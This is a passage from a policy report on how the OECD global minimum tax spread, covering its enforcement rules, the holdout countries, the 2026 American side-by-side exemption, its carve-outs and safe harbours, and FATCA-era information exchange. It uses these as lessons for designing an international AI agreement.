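Members of the Inclusive Framework therefore decide which laws are "qualified". A full review of each law would have been slow, so in 2024 they agreed on a fast-track process that gives laws this status for a transitional period, as described in the OECD's *Global minimum tax release of compilation of qualified legislation* (2025). A government certifies that its own law meets the standard and sends the certification to the other members. Once the process is complete, the OECD adds the law to a public record, and the law counts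 as qualified from the date it took effect.

This is a light form of peer review, since it starts with each government's self-assessment, but it has been quick. It gives governments a reason to follow the model rules closely, because a government loses its first claim on the money if other countries do not recognise its top-up tax. National governments also write the results into their own law. In March 2026 Australia updated its legal list of qualifying foreign taxes to match the OECD's record, according to RegFollower.

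### Whether the backstop rule breaks tax treaties

The parent-country rule has caused few legal disputes, because a parent company owns the profits of its subsidiaries. But under the backstop, France in the example charges the group's French company more tax because of the profits of the subsidiary in the low-tax country, even though the French company owns no part of that subsidiary. Critics such as the law professor Jinyan Li argue that the backstop departs from tax treaties, which generally protect a foreign company's profits from tax in a country where it has no substantial presence.

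Defenders reply that the French company pays the tax, and that France is free to tax French companies. The law professors Allison Christians and Stephen Shay argue that the rule is consistent with American tax treaties. Michael Schler, a tax lawyer, thinks the difference between owning a company and belonging to the same group is too subtle to make a tax based on one lawful and a tax based on the other unlawful.

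Cui agrees that the model rules describe a tax on the French company's own profits. But this defence weakens the argument that countries gain by joining. If France is only taxing profits earned in France, it is not collecting tax that the low-tax country left uncollected. France could have raised its tax on the French company at any time, and the group may still respond, as before, by investing less in France.

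Cui also objects more broadly to using an ordinary tax as a sanction. If France may penalise a group because another country taxes companies lightly, it could arguably do the same over that country's wealth taxes or fossil fuel subsidies. Some defenders answer that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Others point out that more than 130 governments endorsed the deal in 2021. Cui replies that the 2021 statements were not binding. A common practice becomes customary law only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and a government that objects to the backstop shows that it does not believe this.

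By mid-2024, according to Cui, nobody had challenged the tax in court. Governments narrowed the backstop in 2026 under threat of American retaliation, not because of a court ruling.

### Which parts of the design worked

The domestic top-up tax did the most to draw in low-tax countries. It let them collect money their companies would otherwise have paid to other countries, without raising taxes on small local businesses.

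Low-tax countries needed to believe that another country would collect the tax if they did not. The parent-country rule made this believable, mainly because EU governments had bound themselves to apply it through a directive that the EU's courts can enforce. The minimum tax therefore spread without a treaty of its own, but with help from the much older EU treaties. An AI agreement that spread through national laws would need some other group of countries willing to commit first.

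Nobody has properly tested the backstop rule. Vella calls it perhaps the key part of the mechanism, and it was meant to deal with a large country that refused to join. Most EU countries began to apply it only for 2025. A temporary safe harbour already protected American groups' domestic profits, and from 2026 the side-by-side arrangement exempted those groups altogether. The rule could therefore reach only their low-taxed foreign profits, and only for about a year. The threat of it may still have influenced some governments, but it did not keep the United States in the agreement. A similar backstop for compute would copy the part of the design with the least evidence to support it.

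The American exemption also gives low-tax countries less reason to apply their domestic top-up taxes to American groups than they had when they joined. If a low-tax country stops collecting from an American group, no other country can now use the parent-country rule or the backstop to take the money. Vella warned in 2025 that countries might repeal their top-up taxes to attract American companies. The OECD stresses in its *Keynote address to EU tax symposium* (2026) that these taxes still apply to every group, wherever it has its headquarters. The United States also has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, so an American group would not keep everything that a low-tax country gave up. Still, if Cui is right, the system will start to unravel as low-tax countries stop taxing American groups.

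## Countries that held out, and what they obtained

A holdout is a country that refuses, delays or leaves an agreement when its absence matters to the others. The others lose nothing when a country with no large multinationals and no shifted profits stays away, so they have no reason to offer it anything. Among the countries that did matter to the minimum tax, some refused to sign, some signed after obtaining a concession, and others signed but passed no law. The United States signed, passed no law for three years, and then left and bargained from outside, which got it far more than any other country obtained.

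### Refusing to sign

Nine members had not joined the deal when 130 others announced it on 1 July 2021. ICAEW's *OECD 130 countries back international tax reform* lists eight that did not accept the terms: Barbados, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Kenya, Nigeria, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sri Lanka. Peru abstained because it was waiting for a new government. Peru and Saint Vincent joined within days, according to the Washington Examiner's *The seven countries holding out against the US-backed global minimum tax*, and Barbados, Estonia, Hungary and Ireland followed by October. Pakistan signed in July but later withdrew, as Tax Journal noted, so the final holdouts were Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

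The Irish Times suggested at the time that Kenya and Nigeria might be making a point about what the deal offered developing countries. The other members went ahead anyway. Few groups above the 750 million euro threshold have their headquarters in any of the four countries, and because each country adopted the rules through its own laws, Kenya's refusal could not stop Germany from adopting them. By the definition above, the four were barely holdouts, and they hardly delayed the negotiations.

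### The price of the Irish and Hungarian signatures

Ireland, Hungary and Estonia were harder to leave out. All three belong to the European Union, where a single government can block a tax directive. Many American multinationals also booked their European profits in Ireland.

Ireland supported most of the deal but objected to a minimum of "at least" 15 percent, because the wording left room for a higher rate later. Negotiators removed "at least" after Irish lobbying, according to Pinsent Masons' *OECD multinational tax proposals agreed by 136 countries*. The European Commission also assured Ireland that it could keep its 12.5 percent rate for smaller companies. The Government of Ireland's *Ireland joins OECD International Tax agreement* put the number of groups facing the 15 percent rate at 56 Irish and 1,500 foreign-owned multinationals, with no change for more than 160,000 businesses.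 The deal had never covered those smaller businesses, so letting Ireland keep their lower rate was more a reassurance than a concession, though it must have made the deal easier to defend at home.

Ireland spent months resisting the minimum tax. Its finance department had estimated that the overall agreement would cost the country more than 2 billion euros a year, The Irish Times reported in July 2021. The government now expects the top-up tax to bring in 5 billion euros in 2027. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the estimate also covered Pillar One, which has not taken effect.

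Hungary wanted to protect its 9 percent corporate tax rate. The Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary's Pathway to Joining the Global Minimum Tax Agreement* reports that the government began to soften its position after its foreign minister discussed the deal with the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in early October 2021. CEE Legal Matters lists the terms on which Hungary joined on 8 October. Hungary would keep its 9 percent rate and collect the difference between that and the global minimum through a separate tax. Companies could deduct part of their payroll and assets from the profits subject to the minimum, and could deduct more during a ten-year transition. Negotiators had first proposed five years, according to an article that News Sniffer archived.

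Under Hungarian law, according to EY, a group could exclude 8 percent of the value of its tangible assets and 10 percent of its payroll costs in 2024, with both figures falling to 5 percent over a ten-year transition. Negotiators put the longer transition into the common rules, so groups with factories in any country benefit from it. Hungary's signature therefore cost other governments some revenue too.

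### The European vetoes of 2022

Hungary and Poland had signed the deal but could still vote against the EU directive that would turn it into law. Poland blocked the directive first, in the spring of 2022, and demanded a legal guarantee that Pillar One would follow. It dropped its objection in June, around the time the EU approved a Polish recovery plan worth roughly 35 billion euros after a long dispute over the independence of Polish judges. Poland never presented this as an exchange, so the link is an inference from the timing.

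Hungary then announced its own opposition at the June meeting of finance ministers. Its government argued that the directive would raise taxes, make Hungary less competitive and eliminate jobs, according to Andersen's *Hungary has given in*. This exchange was more open, with EU governments settling several disputes with Hungary in one package in December. They approved its recovery plan, worth 5.8 billion euros, and reduced their freeze on other EU funding from 7.5 billion to 6.3 billion. Hungary dropped its vetoes of the minimum tax and of an 18 billion euro loan to Ukraine. Poland then delayed the directive a few more days with a last objection.

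Hungary may have obtained something on tax as well. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said that an official EU letter accepted the country's local business tax as counting towards the 15 percent, according to OECDPillars. Towns levy this tax at up to 2 percent. If it took exactly 2 percent of a company's profit, the company would already be paying 11 percent, and the top-up would fall from 6 percent of profit to 4. (The local tax allows fewer deductions than the corporate tax, so the real effect could be larger.)

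Both governments were able to use a vote on tax to bargain over other things because the EU had money they wanted. The Inclusive Framework has no such funds. A global AI agreement might not have any either, in which case its members would have to win over a holdout by changing the agreement itself.

### Signing without legislating

China and India both signed in July 2021 after weeks of difficult negotiations, according to The Irish Times. Retail Banker International noted that neither has implemented the minimum tax, but signing did not oblige them to. China's signature still had some value to the other signatories, because by signing, China accepted that they could apply the rules to Chinese companies.

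Delay was also common inside the EU, even though the directive bound governments there. By November 2024, 18 of the 27 member states had introduced both the parent-country rule and the domestic top-up tax, according to the Tax Foundation's *Pillar Two Implementation in Europe, 2024* (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had used an option in the directive to defer for six years, although Slovakia introduced a domestic top-up tax anyway. Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain were late without permission to defer.

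Signatures are a poor measure of progress. By May 2026 the OECD recognised only about a third as many parent-country rules as there had been signatories in October 2021. The United States, which had pressed other countries to sign, was the most important signatory that had not legislated.

### How the United States went from sponsor to outsider

The American Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, agreed to the deal in October 2021, but only Congress could change American tax law. In November the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the existing minimum tax on companies' foreign profits to about 15 percent and applied it country by country. The Senate was evenly divided, so the Democrats needed all their votes, and Senator Joe Manchin withheld his. In August 2022 Congress instead passed the corporate alternative minimum tax, which sets a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits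 that the largest companies report to their shareholders but did not meet the OECD's rules.

Other governments enacted those rules, including a backstop that could reach American companies. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump responded with a White House memorandum, *The Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025). He told the Treasury to notify the OECD that American commitments had no force unless Congress adopted them. This changed little in law, because Congress had not adopted any. More importantly, he told the Treasury to list, within 60 days, possible measures against countries whose taxes reached American companies abroad or hit them disproportionately. A few days earlier Scott Bessent, soon to be Treasury secretary, had called following through with the deal a "grave mistake", according to *Trump effectively pulls US out of global corporate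 tax deal*.

In May 2025 House Republicans put such a measure into their tax and spending bill as section 899, which the press called the "revenge tax". It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries with taxes the United States considered unfair, including the backstop rule and digital services taxes. The House version would have raised rates by 5 percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 20. A government that used the backstop could have collected some money from American groups, but its own companies would then have paid more tax on their American income.

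The threat worked quickly. On 26 June Bessent announced that an understanding with the other G7 members was coming. Republican leaders then agreed to drop section 899, according to EY (2025). Two days later the G7 (2025) published a statement accepting a "side-by-side" system that would fully exclude American groups from the parent-country rule and the backstop, on both domestic and foreign profits. The statement called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. The other six governments had given up a right to tax in exchange for the withdrawal of a proposal that the House had passed five weeks earlier.

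### From seven countries to 147

The G7 could not change the rules alone, because tax agreements at the OECD need consensus. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD's 'Side-by-Side' Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025) quotes a confidential document containing critical comments that 28 countries submitted in July 2025. China said any approach that singled out one country would violate fair competition. Belgium saw a potential risk to the integrity of the whole tax, and Finland was not convinced that its companies would compete on equal terms. Even Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which had accepted the side-by-side plan in June, asked the United States for more economic analysis. India asked the negotiators to accommodate other countries' concerns as well as those of the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Rework Minimum Tax to Appease US as Concerns Mount*.

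Estonia objected to a more technical American idea, the push-down. Suppose an American group's subsidiary owes a 10 million euro top-up to the country where it operates, and the parent company has paid 6 million in American tax on the same profit. With a push-down, the subsidiary could count that 6 million as tax paid locally, so the local government would collect only 4 million. Estonia argued that a country should not have to give credit for American tax before taxing profits earned on its own territory.

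The US Treasury demanded agreement by 31 December 2025, according to CFO Dive. The date mattered because the temporary safe harbour that shielded American groups' domestic profits from the backstop was about to expire. *Estonia Blocks OECD Adopting US' Global Min. Tax Exemption* (Pinner, 2025) reported on 10 December that Estonia had formally opposed the plan. Estonia wanted the same treatment as the United States, complaining that it had little to gain from the minimum tax and faced a heavy administrative burden. Eide Bailly (2025) lists the other objectors as China, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia, and adds that Poland had protested earlier but decided to keep supporting the measure.

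These objectors include all five EU members that had deferred the tax. This may be because they host few multinational headquarters, so the tax brought them paperwork but little revenue. The American exemption gave them a chance to ask for relief too.

They did not hold out for long. On 18 December the Czech finance ministry confirmed that it had joined the consensus, and people familiar with the talks said Estonia had dropped its opposition the same day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025). The members adopted the package on 5 January 2026, five days after the American deadline and less than a year after Trump's memorandum.

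The objectors obtained little that is visible in the final text. The package rules out the push-down for domestic top-up taxes, but so did the earlier rules. It also sets out general criteria, which in principle satisfy the demand for equal treatment, but Estonia would struggle to meet them because it taxes profits only when companies distribute them to shareholders.

Estonia in 2025 had much the same formal power as Hungary in 2022, since each could block a decision that required unanimity. Hungary held out for six months against partners that had frozen billions of euros it wanted. Estonia held out for about a week against a plan that every large Western economy had already accepted. The United States relied on its ability to tax the other members' companies rather than on a veto. In this case, at least, holdouts' gains seem to have depended on what they could trade or threaten, and a veto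 by itself was of little use.

### What American groups escape and what they still owe

The terms are in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). If an American group chooses the side-by-side safe harbour, its top-up tax under the parent-country rule and the backstop is zero everywhere in the world. Domestic top-up taxes still apply in full. The effect depends on where the group's low-taxed profit arises:

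| Location of the profit | Up to 2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Country with a domestic top-up tax | That country collects the top-up | No change |
| Foreign country without one | Other countries can collect the top-up | Only the United States can collect more, under its own minimum tax |
| United States | A temporary safe harbour blocks the backstop | The new exemption blocks the backstop |

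The exemption does not cover earlier years. Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard were among the American companies that paid extra tax for 2025 to reach the minimum, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026). American groups must still file information returns, although from 2026 they can leave out much of the detail.

In theory any country can qualify for the exemption. It must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, and either a domestic top-up tax or a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits in companies' accounts. It must also tax its companies' foreign profits broadly, whether or not they bring the money home, and give them credit for domestic top-up taxes paid abroad. There must be no material risk that its companies, taken together, pay less than 15 percent at home or abroad. In 2022 Congress passed an alternative minimum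 tax instead of adopting the OECD's rules, and that tax helped the United States qualify for an exemption from them. A second, narrower safe harbour protects only a group's profits in its headquarters country.

Milin and Georges argue in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the members designed these criteria to mirror existing American law. They write for the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, and they doubt that the United States meets the last test. Its minimum tax on foreign profits has a rate of only 12.6 to 14 percent. Unlike the OECD's, it covers American multinationals of every size, but it exempts income from oil and gas extraction.

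The larger weakness is that the American tax is calculated on a group's foreign profits as a whole. Milin and Georges give the example of a company that earns 100 dollars in each of two countries and pays 20 dollars of tax in one and nothing in the other. Its average rate is 10 percent, so a worldwide minimum of 15 percent would cost it another 10 dollars. A country-by-country minimum would cost it another 15 dollars, because the tax it paid in the first country would not count toward the minimum in the second.

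Averaging also increases the gain from shifting profits. Suppose a group earns 200 million dollars in a country with a 30 percent tax rate and pays 60 million. If it moves half of the profit to a country with no tax, its bill drops to 30 million. That is 15 percent of its total profit, so a 15 percent worldwide minimum adds no tax and the group saves 30 million. Under a country-by-country minimum, it would owe 15 million on the profit it moved and save only 15 million.

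None of this helps the group if the zero-tax country has a domestic top-up tax, because that country then collects the 15 million itself. The damage from the exemption therefore depends on how many low-tax countries keep such taxes. The OECD's qualifying test has the same weakness as American law, because it also uses the overall rate on companies' foreign profits rather than the rate in each country.

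### A rescue or a rewriting

The members promised to review the arrangement by 2029, in what they call a stocktake. They will look at how many countries have domestic top-up taxes, whether American groups have gained a competitive advantage, and whether companies are moving profits to low-tax countries without a top-up tax or relocating their headquarters. They have committed to act on any substantial risk they find but have not decided how. The United States would presumably have to agree to any remedy, given the consensus rule.

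Governments have started to apply the exemption. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* (2026), the European Commission confirmed that member states should implement it under the existing directive, so the EU did not need another unanimous vote. The Isle of Man's treasury made an order to bring the package into its law in June 2026, as OECDPillars records, and Liechtenstein's government has proposed a bill to do the same. Other countries can apply for the same treatment in 2027 or 2028.

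Defenders of the exemption say it saved the tax. Goldstein argues that without a compromise, American retaliation would have wrecked the project and left no minimum on corporate taxes. Milin and Georges call the arrangement regrettable and unnecessary, but they too prefer it to a collapse or to the punitive measures that American politicians were threatening. Later events mostly support the defenders' view. The OECD's count of domestic top-up taxes kept growing despite the dispute, and in September 2026 the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* observed that the framework had not collapsed, although some had expected it to.

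The exemption also showed that the largest member could rewrite the rules after the others had built their laws around them. Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that Bessent called it a "historic victory" for American sovereignty. The description is fair, because the United States kept its own tax system, freed its companies from two of the three rules and withdrew only a threat in return. China also signed the deal and has not implemented it, but Chinese groups remain subject to both rules.

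Both readings can be right, because they concern different parts of the system. The domestic top-up tax survived, and low-tax countries still collect revenue from it, but the means of forcing a large headquarters country to comply was lost at its first serious challenge. Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed section 899, so the other governments may have conceded more than they had to. Holding out, though, would have risked their own companies' American income. For anyone planning an agreement that depends on restraining its most powerful member, the loss of that enforcement matters more than the survival of the top-up taxes.

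## Thresholds, exclusions and safe harbours

The American exemption was the largest carve-out from the minimum tax, but governments had been narrowing the tax since 2021. They set a size threshold, left out certain industries and organisations, exempted some of the profit from real business activity, and let a few EU countries start late. They also created safe harbours, which are tests that allow a group to treat its top-up tax as zero if it passes. Some of these carve-outs made the tax easier to run without weakening it much, while others let countries keep competing for investment by different means.

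### Companies and countries outside the rules

The threshold of 750 million euros in revenue is the same as the one for country-by-country reports, so the groups above it were already filing those reports. It spares smaller companies a lot of paperwork. It also leaves countries free to compete for those companies with low rates, as Vella points out, which suited Ireland and Hungary. Because the figure is fixed in euros, inflation slowly brings more groups under the tax, but a compute threshold can go out of date much faster.

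The rules exclude governments, pension funds, non-profit organisations and investment funds that head a group. Most countries do not tax governments or pension funds on their income, and a top-up tax would have undone that exemption. International shipping has its own exclusion because many countries tax ships by tonnage instead of profit, so the tax can be a very small share of profit in a good year. The published rules do not record who asked for these exclusions, though countries with large merchant fleets had an obvious interest in the one for shipping.

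The EU directive added an option for member states where no more than twelve large groups are headquartered. They could put off the parent-country rule and the backstop rule for six years, and Estonia and four others did. Presumably small member states asked for this option, since the directive needed their votes. It saves a small tax authority from running a complicated system for a handful of companies. It helps the companies much less, because other EU countries can use the backstop rule to collect top-up tax from groups based in those five countries.

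### The exclusion for payroll and assets

Some governments wanted the minimum tax only to stop companies from moving profits on paper. Others also wanted to limit tax competition for factories and offices. According to Vella, they compromised by excluding from the tax an amount of profit that depends on a group's real activity in a country. In the first year the exclusion was 10 percent of payroll plus 8 percent of the value of tangible assets, and both rates fall to 5 percent by 2033.

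Suppose the subsidiary in the earlier example, which earns 100 million euros and pays 5 percent tax, has a payroll of 120 million and tangible assets worth 100 million. At the first-year rates it can exclude 20 million, made up of 12 million for payroll and 8 million for assets. The 10 percent top-up then applies to 80 million, so the top-up tax falls from 10 million to 8 million. At the 2033 rates the subsidiary could exclude only 11 million and would owe 8.9 million in top-up tax.

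With 20 million excluded, the group pays 13 million in total, or 13 percent of its profit. The low-tax country can reduce this to 12 million by abolishing its ordinary corporate tax and collecting only a domestic top-up tax of 15 percent on the remaining 80 million. Vella identifies this as the lowest countries can go when competing through tax rates, since other countries could collect any shortfall.

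The exclusion most benefits businesses that own a lot of equipment. Even at the final rate of 5 percent, a company with 2 billion euros of chips and buildings in one country could exclude 100 million euros of profit there in a year. That amount would shrink as the equipment lost value. The minimum tax may therefore do little to stop countries from using low taxes to compete for data centres.

### Safe harbours that simplify and safe harbours that forgive

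Without a safe harbour, a group has to work out its tax rate in each country under rules and guidance that ran to 1,099 pages by Vella's count in mid-2025. According to the OECD, the cost of this work was a key concern for businesses. Governments responded with a temporary safe harbour that lets groups use figures from their country-by-country reports. For 2026 and 2027, a group passes the safe harbour's main test in a country if its tax rate on those figures is at least 17 percent. Even this simple test created opportunities for avoidance, and governments had to add complex rules in December 2023 to close them.

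From 2027, groups can use a permanent safe harbour, which takes most of its figures from their financial accounts and requires a tax rate of at least 15 percent. Mayer Brown, a law firm, expects it to spare groups the full calculation in many higher-tax countries. But *The New Pillar Two Framework* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, predicts that the total effort will stay much the same.

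Safe harbours like these should lose little revenue, because they mostly apply where a group would owe no top-up tax anyway. Other safe harbours waive tax that a group would otherwise owe. One protected profits in a group's headquarters country from the backstop rule until the end of 2025, and many observers saw it as a concession to the United States. The American exemption of 2026 is also a safe harbour, and the same package included another for tax incentives.

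### Why a tax credit can beat a low rate

Under the rules, a group's tax rate in a country is the tax it pays there divided by its profit there. An ordinary tax credit reduces the tax paid. The government pays out a refundable credit in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. If the company can get the money within four years, the rules count the credit as extra profit and leave the tax paid unchanged. The reasoning is that a refundable credit works like a grant, which accountants treat as income.

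This makes a large difference. Suppose the low-tax country has a 15 percent rate but gives the subsidiary a 10 million euro credit for research spending. If the credit is ordinary, the subsidiary pays 5 million on 100 million of profit. Its rate is 5 percent and it owes the same 8 million top-up as before. If the credit is refundable, the rules treat the subsidiary as paying 15 million on 110 million of profit. Its rate is 13.6 percent and it owes a top-up of 1.2 million.

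Stricter treatment would have made the minimum tax stronger. Vella finds no public record of a dispute about this, but supposes that countries wanting to compete for investment would have objected. In 2023 governments extended similarly favourable treatment to certain tax credits that companies can sell to one another, again apparently to satisfy the United States.

Under the January 2026 safe harbour, a company can now count an ordinary credit as tax paid, up to a cap, if the credit depends on what the company spends or how much it physically produces. The cap is normally 5.5 percent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is larger. In the example it is 6.6 million, assuming depreciation is less than payroll. The subsidiary adds this to the 5 million it actually pays, which raises its rate to 11.6 percent and cuts the top-up to 2.7 million. A company with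 a refundable credit can count part of it in the same way, up to the same cap.

The table compares three ways the country could reduce the subsidiary's ordinary tax bill to €5 million. It shows the group's total payment in millions of euros, including top-up tax and net of any credit. The payroll and asset exclusion is €20 million in all three cases.

| What the country offers | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
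|---|---|---|
| A 5 percent tax rate | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| A 15 percent rate and an ordinary credit of 10 million | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| A 15 percent rate and a refundable credit of 10 million | 6.2 | 5.4 |

The new safe harbour narrowed the gap in treatment between ordinary and refundable credits, which was its stated purpose, but it also widened the gap between credits and low tax rates. A country that wants to attract a company now has even more reason to offer a credit rather than a low rate.

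Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* (2026) reports that the United States requested the package. American groups had less need of the incentive safe harbour because they had their own exemption, but the American government had reason to want it because it makes the American research credit more useful for attracting foreign groups. Mayer Brown notes that foreign groups with American subsidiaries may now avoid top-up tax on that credit.

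The OECD argues for the safe harbour on the grounds that incentives tied to real activity carry less risk of profit shifting. To qualify, a credit must be open to companies generally, cannot exceed what the company spent, and cannot depend on a private deal with the government. Credits for production must depend on the quantity produced, not its value. The OECD acknowledges that a government could still design an incentive that fits the definition but serves to cancel out the minimum tax, and it plans to monitor for this. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* calls the safe harbour a fundamental departure from the earlier approach.

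### How much revenue the tax raises and loses

The EU Tax Observatory (2021), a research centre, modelled the payroll and asset exclusion in July, before governments settled the final terms. It estimated that an exclusion would cut the EU's revenue from a minimum tax by 15 to 30 percent, depending on the size of the exclusion and the minimum rate. At a minimum rate of 25 percent, for example, a 5 percent exclusion would reduce revenue from 168 billion euros to 132 billion.

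The EU Tax Observatory's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Tax* (October 2021) used country-by-country data to simulate a 15 percent tax without exclusions. The EU would gain more than 80 billion euros a year, the United States about 57 billion and China about 6 billion. Rich countries gained so much because most multinationals have their headquarters there. That division is now out of date because domestic top-up taxes apply first.

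OECD economists Hugger, González Cabral and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed estimate of the revenue gain in *The Global Minimum Tax and the taxation of MNE profit*. They mapped the profits of large multinationals by country for 2017 to 2020, estimated how much less profit companies would shift, and applied the top-up tax to the low-taxed profit that remained. They put the gain at 155 to 192 billion dollars a year, or 6.5 to 8.1 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. About a third comes from reduced profit shifting and the rest from the top-up tax.

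Hugger and colleagues also calculated that the payroll and asset exclusion covers 29.8 percent of all profit at the first-year rates and 20.5 percent at the final rates. The loss of revenue differs from these shares because the exclusion shelters more profit in higher-tax countries than in tax havens, and a factory that already pays 25 percent owes no top-up tax either way.

The tax's estimated effect also depends on which exclusion rates are used. In its summary of this work, the OECD (2024) reported that the minimum tax would reduce low-taxed profit by about 80 percent. That estimate uses the final rates, which apply only from 2033. At the first-year rates, the reduction would be about 70 percent.

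All these estimates are probably too high now. Hugger and colleagues assumed that 70 to 100 percent of Inclusive Framework members, apart from some countries with no corporate tax, would adopt all three collecting rules. By May 2026, only about a third of members had a domestic top-up tax that the OECD recognised. The estimate also predates the American exemption and the incentive safe harbour by two years. The economists could not identify refundable credits in their data, so the estimate misses much of what governments may give back as subsidies.

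### From low rates to subsidies

Refundable credits can make it worthwhile to shift profits again. Vella gives the example of a group that earns 1,000 dollars in a country with a 15 percent rate and pays 150 dollars in tax. It could move that profit to a country whose only corporate tax is a domestic top-up tax. If it also hires staff there for 100 dollars and they bring in 100 dollars of revenue, the payroll exclusion saves the group less than a dollar. But if the second country covers the whole cost of the staff with a refundable credit, the group saves about 86 dollars. The second country still collects 64 dollars more than it pays out, while the first loses 150 dollars.

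Some governments have already changed how they compete. Barbados introduced refundable credits for jobs and for research in 2024, with a safeguard against claims for unreasonable payrolls. Vella expects countries that competed hard before the minimum tax to keep competing through grants and credits. Rich countries can afford these more easily than poor ones, which used to rely on low tax rates to make up for worse roads or less stable politics.

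It is also hard to tell which subsidies break the rules. A country's top-up tax can lose its recognised status if the country hands the money back through related benefits. Whether a benefit counts as related depends partly on whether it fits the rules' intended outcomes. Vella argues that this test is circular, because the rules came from a compromise over how much competition to allow and contain no principle for settling new cases. Reviewers may therefore decide such cases on political grounds.

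Without the carve-outs, governments with such different aims would probably not have agreed on the tax. Vella, who is otherwise critical of the minimum tax, regards the payroll and asset exclusion as a predictable concession to reach agreement, though the EU Tax Observatory has called it a loophole. Competition through subsidies may also do less harm than competition through tax rates, because a company has to hire people or build something to earn a research or production credit but can exploit a low rate by moving a patent on paper. Bloomberg Tax describes the incentive safe harbour as a return to the original aim of stopping profit shifting without discouraging real investment.

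This defence works better for the payroll and asset exclusion, which follows a formula and shrinks over time, than for refundable credits, which have no cap. This suggests that an AI agreement would face a similar choice. If governments limited the training of large models but exempted some purpose, such as medical research, each government would have a reason to define that purpose broadly and subsidise it. But they might still need the exemption to reach an agreement.

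### Which carve-outs expire

Governments presented several of the carve-outs as temporary help while companies and tax authorities adjusted. Their current status is as follows.

| Carve-out | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Size threshold of 750 million euros | No end date |
| Shipping, pension funds, governments and similar bodies | No end date |
| Payroll and asset exclusion | No end date, but the rates fall to 5 percent by 2033 |
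| Delayed start for five EU countries | After the 2029 fiscal year |
| Safe harbour using country-by-country reports | Extended by a year, to fiscal years that begin by the end of 2027 |
| Simplified safe harbour using financial accounts | Permanent |
| Temporary protection of headquarters profits from the backstop | Expired at the end of 2025 |
| American exemption and the narrower safe harbour for headquarters profits | No end date, but under review by 2029 |
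| Safe harbour for tax incentives | No end date |

Both temporary safe harbours now have lasting successors, which are the simplified test based on financial accounts and, for American groups, the side-by-side exemption. The payroll and asset exclusion is shrinking on schedule. The delay for the five EU countries has not yet ended, and they may ask for more time when it does.

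## Agreements to report on AI models

Governments have generally found it easier to exchange tax information than to share tax revenue. More than a hundred now exchange data on bank accounts, while the Pillar One treaty, which would share revenue, is still not in force. Tax reporting is therefore an encouraging precedent for AI reporting, although it spread only after the United States threatened foreign banks.

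### How an American law broke bank secrecy

President Obama signed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) on 18 March 2010. It requires banks outside the United States to report the accounts of American customers to the Internal Revenue Service. If a bank refuses, the United States can withhold 30 percent of the payments the bank receives from American sources. A bank that received 1 billion dollars a year in American interest and dividends would lose 300 million, whether or not it made a profit. Reporting and withholding took effect on 1 July 2014, according to The Tax Adviser.

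Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' laws protecting customer data. *IEIM400040*, a page from the manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, describes this problem for British banks. In July 2012 the US Treasury published a model agreement to deal with it, developed with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to FM magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion* (2012). Britain signed its own version that September. British banks now report to HMRC, and those that do are not subject to the withholding.

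Hakelberg's *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020) describes how the law led banks in countries that sold secrecy to lobby their governments to abolish secrecy rules, because none of the banks could afford the penalty. Austria had written bank secrecy into its constitution and could veto any EU directive on direct taxation, as it had done many times. Its chancellor gave in anyway in May 2013, a few months before an election. Austria could not limit the concession to the United States, because an EU directive required it to give other member states the same cooperation. By 2018 all the traditional secrecy jurisdictions had joined a multilateral agreement on automatic exchange of information.

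This result contradicted a common theory that the last tax haven to keep its secrecy should gain the most, because customers can move their money there when other havens give theirs up. Hakelberg replies that the money usually comes from a large economy and needs access to it, and customers can't escape that economy's rules by changing havens. In *Coercion in international tax cooperation*, Hakelberg (2016) had already argued that coercion by a great power, meaning a country with a large internal market, seems to be a prerequisite for tax cooperation. The decade before FATCA supports this, since havens then faced only a blacklist and signed very few agreements.

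### The standard that the United States did not join

The OECD then wrote a general version of the American system, called the Common Reporting Standard. G20 finance ministers endorsed it in February 2014 and the full text came out on 21 July, according to International Tax Review's *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard* (2014). The OECD said that the FATCA agreements had been a catalyst, as International Adviser reported. Under the standard, a bank in Singapore reports its French customers' accounts to the Singaporean tax authority, which sends the data to France once a year.

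About 100 jurisdictions promised in 2014 to start exchanging financial account information in 2017 or 2018. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) finds that 97 percent of the jurisdictions that were due to start have done so. In 2024 they exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly 13 trillion euros, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). Miller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Minimum Tax*, credits FATCA and the AEOI standard with better transparency but calls them fragmented and open to circumvention.

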